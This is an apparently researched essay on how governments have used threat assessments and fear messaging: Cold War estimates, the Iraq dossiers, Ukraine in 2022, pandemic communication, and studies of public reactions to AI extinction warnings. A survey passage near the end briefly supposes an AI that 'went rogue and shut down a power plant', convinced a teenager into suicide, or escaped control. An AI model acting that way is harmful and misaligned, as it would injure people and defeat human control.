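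Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and satellite photographs settled the question of a missile gap in 1961. In a September estimate, also in the Office of the Historian's collection, analysts sharply reduced their figure for Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was probably about four. Kennedy had won the 1960 popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have decided the election, but nobody has shown that the missile gap did.

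### Team B

By the mid-1970s the complaint had reversed, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought official estimates were understating Soviet strength. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. CIA director William Colby put the idea off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

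The outsiders became known as Team B, although there were three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied the strength of Soviet air defences. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Its members included Nitze, who had worked on both NSC-68 and the Gaither report. This panel concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Newspapers printed leaked accounts of its work that December.

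The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes outside review as legitimate and the technical panels as constructive. But the committee thought that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome, since they represented only one segment of opinion. The committee could not identify the source of the leaks, which had given the public a garbled and one-sided account.

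Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make official estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that if the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without considering its accuracy.

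Wallop's point is a good one, but neither side was consistently more accurate. The official estimates had understated the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. Team B then made large errors in the other direction, for example by predicting about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union deployed. The CIA concluded in a 1989 review that its forecasts since 1974 had generally overstated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. If even the official forecasts were too high, Team B's demand for bleaker ones was hard to justify.

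Part of Team B's reasoning was also hard to test. In its report, which the CIA has released as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), Pipes's panel noted no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway.

Team B's criticisms of the CIA's methods still have defenders, and they could be right even though many of its numbers were wrong. A reviewer commenting on Team B's report (CIA, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*) called the charge that analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic", but agreed that they did too little to understand Soviet thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the weaknesses Team B identified, such as considering each weapons programme in isolation, still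 affect American assessments.

The leaks had no obvious immediate effect on public opinion. In both 1976 and 1978, about a quarter of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, said the country spent too little on the military. The share rose to 56% in early 1980, after Iranians took American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Team B may have given politicians arguments to use at that point, but the timing suggests that the hostage-taking and the invasion caused most of the shift.

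### The British dossier on Iraq

There is much more evidence on Iraq, because several inquiries compared secret assessments with what officials told the public. The longest was Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, which reported in 2016. Its central documents came from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers.

In February 2002 Tony Blair's office commissioned a public paper on weapons of mass destruction in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Iraq. British officials considered Iraq the least serious of the four. When the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft in March, he asked whether Iraq should come first and have more text. He commented that the paper had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat and that it "does not quite do this yet." Officials then advised Straw that the evidence would not convince the public of an imminent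 threat, and the government postponed publication.

The political situation had changed by that September, but nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that Iraq's weapons programmes had suddenly advanced. Newspapers were speculating that Britain and the United States had already decided on war, and Blair announced that he would publish a dossier. He wanted readers to see it as the JIC's work so that it would carry authority, and he made the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, responsible for producing it.

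The JIC's private warnings about its evidence had been plain. In March 2002 it called intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In August it said it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, when UN inspectors left. On 9 September it repeated that intelligence "remains limited". Ministers had access to these warnings, but readers of the dossier published on 24 September mostly did not.

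Blair went further in the foreword, writing that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still making chemical and biological weapons, was trying to develop nuclear ones, and had extended the range of his missiles. The Iraq Inquiry found that the intelligence had not established the chemical and biological claim or the nuclear claim beyond doubt, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so.

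Even well-supported claims can become doubtful in combination. Suppose that analysts thought each of three independent claims was 80% likely. The chance that all three were true would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. A reader who learns that the claims are beyond doubt would treat something little better than a coin toss as certain. The claims about Iraq were not independent, because all of them drew on an assumption that Saddam was hiding weapons. That made it more likely that they would be right or wrong together.

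The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence was vague, but analysts thought it referred to troops moving short-range battlefield munitions from nearby stores, an ordinary army procedure. The drafters left this explanation out, and some newspapers reported that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes. In the terms of fear-appeal research, the omission increased perceived susceptibility, because the claim now seemed to describe an immediate danger to British people.

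### The American estimate

The United States produced its main assessment of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, after members of Congress asked for one. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint view of the American intelligence agencies and includes any disagreements. Analysts wrote it in about three weeks and concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A few days later the CIA published an unclassified version for the public as a white paper.

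The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the white paper with the secret estimate in 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the white paper omitted important dissents, overstated what the agencies knew and, in one case, added threatening language. Global Policy Forum reproduces a news report with examples of the missing caveats. The table lists these changes alongside similar ones in Britain.

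| Secret assessment | Public version |
| --- | --- |
| Britain: intelligence "remains limited" | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture" |
| Britain: munitions could be ready for firing within 20–45 minutes; analysts believed these were battlefield weapons | Some weapons are ready within 45 minutes; no mention of the type |
| US: "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and nerve agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
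| US: "we have little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile | Omitted |
| US: Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals | Dissent omitted |
| US: biological weapons that Iraq could deliver in several ways | Adds that the target could be the US homeland |

In documents that the National Security Archive has published, the historian John Prados found a draft of the white paper from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. The draft shows that officials were preparing a public case before analysts had completed their most authoritative review, although officials may simply have begun with older assessments and updated them.

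Congress authorised war on 10 and 11 October. Members could read the full estimate in a secure room, but most, like the public, relied on the shortened version. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the estimate's summary.

### Overstatement and deception

After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission called the American intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. These findings show that the warning was false, but not whether the people who gave it believed it.

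The inquiries agree more on whether the intelligence was overstated than on why. In 2004 the Senate committee found that the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift from earlier assessments suggested undue political influence, though it did not prove it.

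The Senate committee's 2008 report, which most of its Republican members opposed, examined politicians' own statements. Intelligence at the time broadly supported many of the Bush administration's claims about weapons, though officials often left out the uncertainty. The intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners. Officials could not blame the intelligence agencies for those suggestions, which makes the suggestions stronger evidence of dishonesty than the errors about weapons.

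In Britain, a 2004 review led by Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, found no evidence of deliberate distortion in the JIC's assessments. It concluded that the dossier's judgements went as far as the intelligence allowed but no further, and that leaving out the warnings was a serious weakness. It also criticised the decision to publish the dossier under the JIC's name, which led people to rely on the intelligence more than was justified.

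The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, and it did not question that Blair believed what he wrote in the foreword. But it concluded that by stating his own beliefs there instead of the JIC's conclusions, he had deliberately chosen wording that went beyond the committee's judgements. Middle East Eye's *Jumping the gun* quotes Blair's response that the report should end allegations of "bad faith, lies or deceit". A commentator in The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* agreed that the charge of lying seemed false.

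Blair plausibly believed that Iraq had the weapons. Even Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, later wrote that he had privately suspected Iraq of keeping banned items. But that belief does not excuse a false account of the evidence. Blair had access to the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings, and "beyond doubt" was a claim about the strength of the intelligence as well as about Iraq. The record supports the conclusion that he seriously overstated the evidence much better than the conclusion that he invented a threat he did not believe in.

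The failure to reassess the intelligence was at least as damaging. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By 14 February 2003 they had found no weapons of mass destruction, and Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that the missing items might not exist. Six days later he warned Tony Blair that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 men and find very little. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have formally reassessed its judgements by early March at the latest. The committee never did, and neither it nor policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons.

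Officials instead treated the lack of discoveries as evidence of skilful hiding. Some allowance for hiding was reasonable, but it should not have left their confidence unchanged. Suppose that an analyst was 90% sure of hidden weapons and thought that any one search had a 70% chance of missing them. After three independent searches that found nothing, the analyst should have been only about 76% sure:

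(0.9 × 0.7³) / (0.9 × 0.7³ + 0.1) ≈ 0.76.

Further failed searches would lower the figure again. Someone who treats each one as evidence of better concealment can never discover that the weapons do not exist.

### Belief in the case for war

Most Americans supported invading Iraq before the war began. Gallup recorded 58% in favour just before Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented intelligence to the UN on 5 February 2003, 63% just after, and 59% less than two weeks later. Powell's speech may have caused a small, brief rise, but the memory of the September 2001 attacks had probably contributed more to public support than the speech did.

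The British dossier did not produce a lasting majority for war. ICM polls for the Guardian found 29% in favour in February 2003, five months after publication, and 38% just before the invasion. Support reached 54% only once British troops were fighting, which looks more like a rally effect than a delayed response to the intelligence. Blair still won the House of Commons vote on military action on 18 March, by 412 to 149.

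Many Americans also came to hold false beliefs about Iraq. In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (2003), Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis analysed polls of 3,334 people, taken from June to September 2003, on three of these beliefs: that the United States had found clear evidence of close cooperation between Saddam and al-Qaeda, that it had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that world opinion had favoured the war. About 60% of respondents held at least one.

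| False beliefs held | Supported the war |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 78% |
| All three | 86% |

This pattern does not show that the false beliefs created support for the war. People who already favoured it may have assumed that the evidence had turned up, or remembered reports of possible discoveries and missed the corrections. About 80% of people who relied mainly on Fox News held at least one false belief, compared with 23% of those who relied on public broadcasting. But viewers choose their news, so politics could also explain part of this gap.

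The Iraq Inquiry thought the dossier had done lasting harm to trust and might make it harder for future governments to win support for policies that depended on intelligence. The next major test of that trust came in 2022.

### Ukraine in 2022

In late 2021 American and British agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and their governments made an unusual amount of the intelligence public. In early December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and supplied satellite photographs of the forces already near the border. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow might install as leader. In February the United States said that Russia had considered filming a fake attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for war.

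Many people doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, often because of the faulty intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. When a State Department spokesman described a fake film that Russia was said to be planning as a pretext, an Associated Press reporter pressed him for evidence, and he could offer only the government's statement. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic. French intelligence thought an invasion was unlikely because Russia would lose too much by it.

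Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, as American officials had warned. They had also expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it held. The fake film they had said Russia was planning never appeared. Russia may have dropped the plan because the Americans exposed it, or may never have intended to go ahead, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

The officials had also been more careful about their uncertainty than their predecessors were over Iraq. Until 18 February, they said they did not know whether Vladimir Putin had made a final decision to invade. The White House stopped calling an invasion "imminent" because, its press secretary explained, the word implied that they knew he had. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided, and cited American intelligence as his reason.

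The United States released intelligence that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the disclosures did not make Americans eager to intervene. In an AP-NORC poll just before the invasion, 26% wanted the United States to play a major role in the conflict. A month later, after weeks of news from the war, 40% did. The disclosures may have had more effect on allied governments, which agreed on sanctions within days of the invasion, but they did not deter the invasion, which was their most ambitious aim.

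### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask when an official uses an assessment to support a policy:

- Purpose: did officials collect the information to find something out, or to support a policy they had already chosen?
- Caveats: does the public version keep the doubts in the private one?
- Dissent: can the public learn which experts disagreed, and why?
- Checking: can outsiders examine any of the evidence for themselves?
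- Revision: do officials change their claims when new evidence arrives?

The table applies the tests to what officials and politicians did at the time. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Purpose | Caveats | Dissent | Checking | Revision | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSC-68, 1950 | Partly to persuade the rest of government | Dropped in speeches | Hidden | Not until 1975 | Some, in later secret versions | Bomb numbers roughly right; ability to attack overstated |
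| Missile gap, 1957–61 | To find out | Mostly lost in leaks and campaigning | Mostly hidden | Very little | Yes, in 1961 | Wrong |
| Team B, 1976 | To challenge existing estimates, with a one-sided panel | Lost in leaks | Published in part in 1978 | Very little | Little | Many forecasts too high |
| British dossier, 2002 | Assessments to inform, dossier to persuade | Mostly dropped | Hidden | Some, through UN inspectors | No | Wrong |
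| US estimate and white paper, 2002 | Estimate to inform, white paper to persuade | Mostly dropped | Mostly omitted | Some, through UN inspectors | No | Wrong |
| Ukraine, 2022 | To find out, then to deter and to rally allies | Mostly kept | Allies disagreed openly | Troops visible, alleged plots not | Yes | Right about the invasion, wrong about Kyiv |

A warning that fails every test can still be true, and six famous cases are too few to show how well the tests predict accuracy. The tests are more useful for judging how much to trust an official's word. If the caveats and dissents are missing, a listener cannot tell a strong assessment from a weak one.

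Purpose is the easiest test to misuse, because almost every government that publishes intelligence wants to persuade someone, as the American and British governments clearly did in 2022. It matters more whether analysts reached their conclusions before anyone knew which answer would be useful. The 2002 British dossier combined assessment and advocacy in one document, so Butler recommended separating them more clearly.

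Checking an intelligence claim can correct it only if officials are willing to revise it. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap because officials accepted the evidence. Inspectors in Iraq had access to suspected sites, but their reports changed little because the US and British governments had already explained away any failure to find weapons.

The Ukraine warning was unusually easy to check. Anyone could look at commercial satellite images of the troops, and within weeks it would be clear whether the prediction was right. An extinction warning cannot be checked by waiting to see whether it comes true, so outsiders would have to examine the narrower claims it depends on. If a government said that an altered virus could end humanity, independent scientists could at least test whether the virus spreads as easily as officials claim and whether laboratories can contain it.

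## Scientific advice and opinion monitoring in the pandemic

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to monitor public behaviour as closely as the virus, because infections would fall only if people kept apart. Officials asked scientists how to persuade the public to comply, and paid for surveys to see whether people were doing so. Some of the resulting papers discuss making people feel more threatened, and critics of AI warnings now cite them as precedents.

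### Britain: "hard-hitting emotional messaging"

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises British ministers in a crisis. On 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown, it asked its behavioural science subgroup, SPI-B, how well people were following the advice to keep apart and how to get more people to follow it. The UK government's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) addressed the second question. Two members drafted it within days, nine more commented on it, and the group acknowledged that much of the evidence had not been peer reviewed.

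In a passage that became notorious, the advisers wrote that many people still did not feel personally threatened, perhaps because few people like them were dying. They recommended raising the "perceived level of personal threat" among the complacent with "hard-hitting emotional messaging". They added that such messages must tell people how to reduce the danger, citing the 2013 meta-analysis of threat and efficacy by Peters, Ruiter and Kok.

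This was one of ten options for the general public. The others included clearer instructions, appeals to protect other people, praise for those who complied, legal compulsion, and practical help for people who would struggle at home. The advisers rated each option on six criteria. They gave messages about threat and messages about responsibility to others the same rating on five, including effectiveness. On the sixth, side effects, they expected positive ones from messages about responsibility but thought those from messages about threat "could be negative". Based on these ratings, officials who had to choose between the two should have chosen responsibility.

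The advisers did not tell anyone to exaggerate, but they did not separate people who underestimated their risk from people who had judged it correctly. Andrew Levin and colleagues later estimated that Covid killed about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds and 4.6% of infected 75-year-olds. A 75-year-old who had underestimated the risk would feel more threatened and be better informed after learning the second figure. A 25-year-old who put her risk of dying if infected at one in 10,000 was right, and a campaign could raise that estimate only by misleading her. An honest message could still have given her a strong reason to stay at home by describing the danger to people she might infect.

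### From advice to advertisements

Advertisements are hard to trace back to the advisers. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), SPI-B's co-chair Brooke Rogers said that the group did not see or approve public messages. Its predecessor had "communications" in its name, but the government dropped the word in 2020 because it considered communications an operational matter. In the Inquiry's report, *Core decision-making and political governance*, Hallett (2025) thought that this reasoning confused the science behind a campaign with the campaign itself. Other behavioural teams worked in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street, and Hallett found that the overlap sometimes left nobody clearly accountable for advice.

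Critics often point to a campaign from January 2021 that showed patients in oxygen masks and asked viewers whether they could look these patients in the eyes and say they were helping by staying at home. The campaign appealed to guilt at least as much as to viewers' fear for themselves.

Private messages between ministers and officials are stronger evidence of an intention to frighten. In December 2020 the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, proposed to an adviser that they "frighten the pants off everyone" with a new strain of the virus. The next month Simon Case, the head of the civil service, called "the fear/guilt factor" vital. The Telegraph published both messages in 2023. The new strain did spread faster, so a warning was justified, but Hancock described his aim as frightening people rather than helping them understand the risk.

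### The advisers' defence

In January 2021 a complaint to the British Psychological Society accused SPI-B's psychologists of recommending fear to make people obey the lockdown. The society's ethics committee dismissed the complaint, and the committee's chair wrote that the psychologists had acted responsibly and competently. The dispute resumed in April 2022, when a medical columnist in the magazine Private Eye quoted the passage on threat without its last sentence, which was about telling people what they could do. SPI-B's four co-chairs replied that the group and an affiliated team had advised against using fear eight times in 2020. On 3 April, for example, they told the Cabinet Office that fear would probably be ineffective and that "protect each other" messages were more promising.

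Rogers also argued that "perceived threat" is a technical term from protection motivation theory. That explains those two words fairly, but it explains "hard-hitting emotional messaging" less well. SPI-B's *Role of behavioural science in the coronavirus outbreak*, written eight days earlier, had already listed higher risk perceptions among the things that might help adherence, so the passage was not a slip. On balance, SPI-B briefly recommended emotional messages about personal danger, as one option among many, and within two weeks it was advising against fear. The documents do not support the charge that it recommended exaggeration.

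### Watching the public

SPI-B had little reliable information about who was ignoring the guidance. In a companion paper, which the Inquiry released in 2025, SPI-B reported that 37% to 54% of people the government had told to shield at home were still seeing friends or relatives from other households. The group did not know how well children or infected households were complying. It called the data "not ideal" and asked for a single government team to measure adherence.

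The Cabinet Office was soon paying for a daily YouGov survey. According to SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020), adherence was high by 1 April. In the ten days since the advisers had described widespread complacency, the government had ordered people to stay at home and deaths had risen steeply. The survey could show that people were complying, but not which of these changes was the reason.

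### Germany: the "shock effect"

The German interior ministry received a paper of its own on 22 March 2020. BMI's *Wie wir COVID-19 unter Kontrolle bekommen* ("How we get Covid-19 under control", 2020) was confidential until websites published it. It combined epidemic modelling, economic scenarios and advice on communication. In its worst-case scenario, more than a million people in Germany would die that year.

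The authors wanted officials to talk less about the fatality rate, because a small percentage that mostly concerned the old sounded unimportant. To achieve the "desired shock effect" (*gewünschte Schockwirkung*), they proposed describing what mass infection would do to people:

- Hospitals would turn the seriously ill away, and they would die at home, gasping for air.
- Children would infect their parents, watch one of them die in agony, and blame themselves for having forgotten to wash their hands.
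- People who seemed to have recovered from a mild case could relapse at any time and die suddenly.

The account of overwhelmed hospitals was plausible, since this was already happening in Italy. The claim about relapses was much weaker. The paper acknowledged that there were reports only of individual cases, but still said that everyone who had caught the virus would remain at risk.

They also used a higher death rate for persuasion than for modelling. In the model, 1.2% of infected people died with good hospital care and 2.0% when hospitals had to ration it. With 70% of Germany's 83 million people infected, the higher rate gives

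0.7 × 83 million × 0.02 ≈ 1.2 million deaths.

In its advice on communication, the paper raised the fatality rate for overloaded hospitals to "well over 3%", which would mean more than 1.7 million deaths. It then compared this rate with 2% for the Spanish flu of 1918, although under its own model the two diseases would have been about equally deadly. This goes beyond giving an accurate sense of risk, but other parts of the paper were more measured. It also called for openness, mass testing, neighbourly help and decisive state action without panic.

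### Who wrote the German paper

In *Strategiepapier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat* (Bundesregierung, 2020), an answer to questions in parliament, the federal government said that outside scientists had written the strategy paper and that the ministry had only coordinated and edited it, including by writing a summary. The scenarios covered what could happen, however unlikely. Asked about the assumptions behind them, the government said it knew nothing beyond what was in the document. It therefore could not have defended the figures if it had used them in public.

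In February 2021 the newspaper Welt am Sonntag reported on emails that a group of lawyers had obtained after a long dispute with the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. According to the newspaper, the interior ministry had sent the scientists an outline and wanted a model that would justify tough restrictions. The government's reply, *Internes Corona-Papier des Bundesministeriums des Innern, für Bau und Heimat* (Bundesregierung, 2021), states that the ministry first approached five scientists from two economic research institutes, the Robert Koch Institute and the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, China. According to the reply, they worked unpaid and recruited others themselves, and the ministry neither set goals for them nor influenced their work. The government said the worst case was included to help prevent it, not because it was the most likely outcome.

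If the ministry sent an outline, that would be hard to reconcile with a purely editorial role, but it would not prove that anyone dictated the results. The paper's influence is also doubtful, because the government said it had never approved or implemented the paper, and federal and state leaders agreed on nationwide contact restrictions the day the ministry received it.

### Canada: a campaign nobody had asked for

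In April 2020 the Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs the armed forces' operations, drew up an "information operations" plan to accompany its pandemic work. *Bringing Afghanistan home* (Jordan, 2020), an article on a strongly partisan socialist website, describes a leaked copy. The plan provided for loudspeaker broadcasts, temporary radio stations and assessments of where unrest might break out.

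Pugliese (2021) reported in the Ottawa Citizen article *Military Leaders Saw Pandemic As Unique Opportunity To Test Propaganda* that the federal government had not requested the plan and the cabinet had not approved it. The chief of the defence staff, Jonathan Vance, shut it down after advisers questioned whether it was legal and ethical. He then asked a retired general, Daniel Gosselin, to find out how it had started. Gosselin concluded that commanders believed they needed no higher approval, and that support for such techniques had spread through many levels of the command. Some saw the pandemic as a "unique opportunity" to try them on Canadians.

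The military also watched what Canadians posted online. According to a timeline by the World Socialist Web Site (2021), the Ottawa Citizen revealed in May 2021 that the military had monitored the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The next month, the acting defence chief and the deputy defence minister admitted that the military had used propaganda techniques and collected information from social media without authorisation. The military then issued new guidelines.

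The Canadian military's pandemic psy op plan was a serious failure of civilian control, but it is a poor example of officials spreading fear of a disease. VICE's *Conspiracy theorists are salivating over a Canadian military psy op report* (2021) describes a small team that briefly planned an operation, and quotes the plan. The planners worried that lockdowns and anxiety would make people behave irrationally. They treated public fear as a problem to manage, and their stated aim was to counter false information.

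### Why people complied

Several early surveys linked a sense of danger to compliance with health advice. Among 1,591 Americans surveyed between 11 and 16 March 2020, the best predictor of social distancing and handwashing was how likely people thought they were to catch the virus. In an international survey of 324 people, Craig Harper and colleagues found that fear of Covid predicted changes in behaviour, while political views did not. These are correlations, and cautious people may be more likely both to worry and to follow advice.

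The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson had better evidence on the effect of rules. They used phone records to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas under different restrictions. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal orders explained only 7 of those points. People had begun to stay away before the orders, stayed away more where more people had died, and moved from busy shops to quieter ones. They seem to have acted out of fear of infection, which followed local deaths rather than advertisements.

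Bahar Tunçgenç and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 people around the world and found that they kept their distance most when they thought their friends and family did. In American experiments in mid-March 2020, messages about protecting the public did more to raise people's intentions to take precautions than messages about protecting themselves, although by late April the two worked about equally well. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov found that when European governments announced lockdowns, people cut non-essential trips more in regions that had trusted politicians more before the pandemic. Some people also needed practical help. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), another adviser criticised the government for withholding support from people who had to isolate, for fear that they would abuse it.

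Perceived danger was therefore one of several causes of compliance, but official campaigns did not necessarily create that perception. Rogers told the Inquiry that neither the January 2021 campaign nor an earlier one, "Anyone can get it, anyone can spread it", had any discernible effect on public worry, which rose with infections and fell when the government acted. She added that Britons were consistently among the least fearful of the 28 nationalities that YouGov surveyed. Rogers was defending her own group, and worry might have fallen if the campaigns had not run. Still, if she is right, the campaigns did not terrify the public or do much to secure its compliance through fear.

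### Trust afterwards

In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people who almost never trusted governments to put the country before their party rose from 23% in 2020 to 45% in 2023. In those years the public also learned of parties in Downing Street during lockdown, two prime ministers resigned and the cost of living rose sharply. No study has separated the effect of frightening messages from the effects of these events, so the claim that the messages destroyed trust is unproven.

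There is better evidence that hypocrisy damaged confidence in the government. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were already surveying tens of thousands of people about the pandemic, found that confidence in the government's handling of it dropped in England within days. It did not drop in Scotland or Wales, where people were judging their own governments.

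Even a trusted message can do harm if people apply it too widely. The Independent's *Government's 'stay at home' messaging may have cost thousands of lives* (2026) reports the Inquiry's finding that "Stay home, protect the NHS, save lives" discouraged people from seeking urgent care. Some were afraid of catching the virus in hospital, while others did not want to be a burden. Some people stayed at home even with heart attacks. Cabinet Office officials had written the slogan without consulting health leaders.

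## AI extinction messages: experiments and polls

People have to judge a warning that AI could end humanity by the argument, the speaker and other news about AI. They cannot check it against the deaths they hear about each day, as they could with official warnings during the pandemic. A few researchers have tested such messages directly. Pollsters have also asked about the danger many times since September 2026, when warnings from inside AI companies became a major news story.

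### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings often say that these warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Other groups saw headlines about AI's benefits, or about harm it already does, such as spreading false information or treating people unfairly.

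The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They were still much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's account of its own team's research.

This result is better evidence than the pandemic surveys against the idea that people have a limited pool of worry, because participants were randomly assigned to read about catastrophe. But they read only a few headlines, and months of coverage could still displace other AI problems from the news and parliamentary debate. The result also concerns worry, not support for any particular law.

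### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

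The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message an average of 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times. In the simplest form of scoring, a message gets the share of its appearances in which people chose it as the most compelling, minus the share in which they chose it as the least. If a message appeared 3,000 times and people picked it as the best 600 times and the worst 900 times, it would score

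(600 − 900) / 3,000 = −0.1.

Every time one message gains a point, another loses one, so some must score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people. A negative score therefore does not mean that the message put people off. Like the climate experiment by Dasandi and colleagues, the study measured which messages people think would persuade them. It had no control group, and it did not give anyone a petition to sign.

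With only three messages per theme, a single message can also change a ranking. The line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Extinction's poor result looks more consistent, since it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth of six, although it is described in the paper's abstract as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

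The researchers work in advocacy and related fields, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In their paper, they argue for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look weak. But an earlier Seismic survey had led them to favour messages about jobs and relationships, and the test confirmed their advice.

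The researchers explain this partly through terror management theory, arguing that people dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own death. The health experiments give little support for this, since fear appeals that mentioned death worked about as well on average as those that did not. The researchers also suggest, more convincingly, that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a child. In the terms of fear-appeal research, messages about children and jobs convey susceptibility as well as severity.

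The most compelling theme may not produce the most political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The advantage of familiar harms may also shrink when people consider a specific incident and penalty. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. About 70% of voters supported holding a company liable if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. A blackout is far from extinction, but the responses suggest that people take a loss of control seriously when they can picture the result.

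### A talk at Harvard

A book talk can explain the danger at much greater length than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

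| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. 61% of people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by about six points. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so an answer of 70% is not a forecast of what will happen if governments act.

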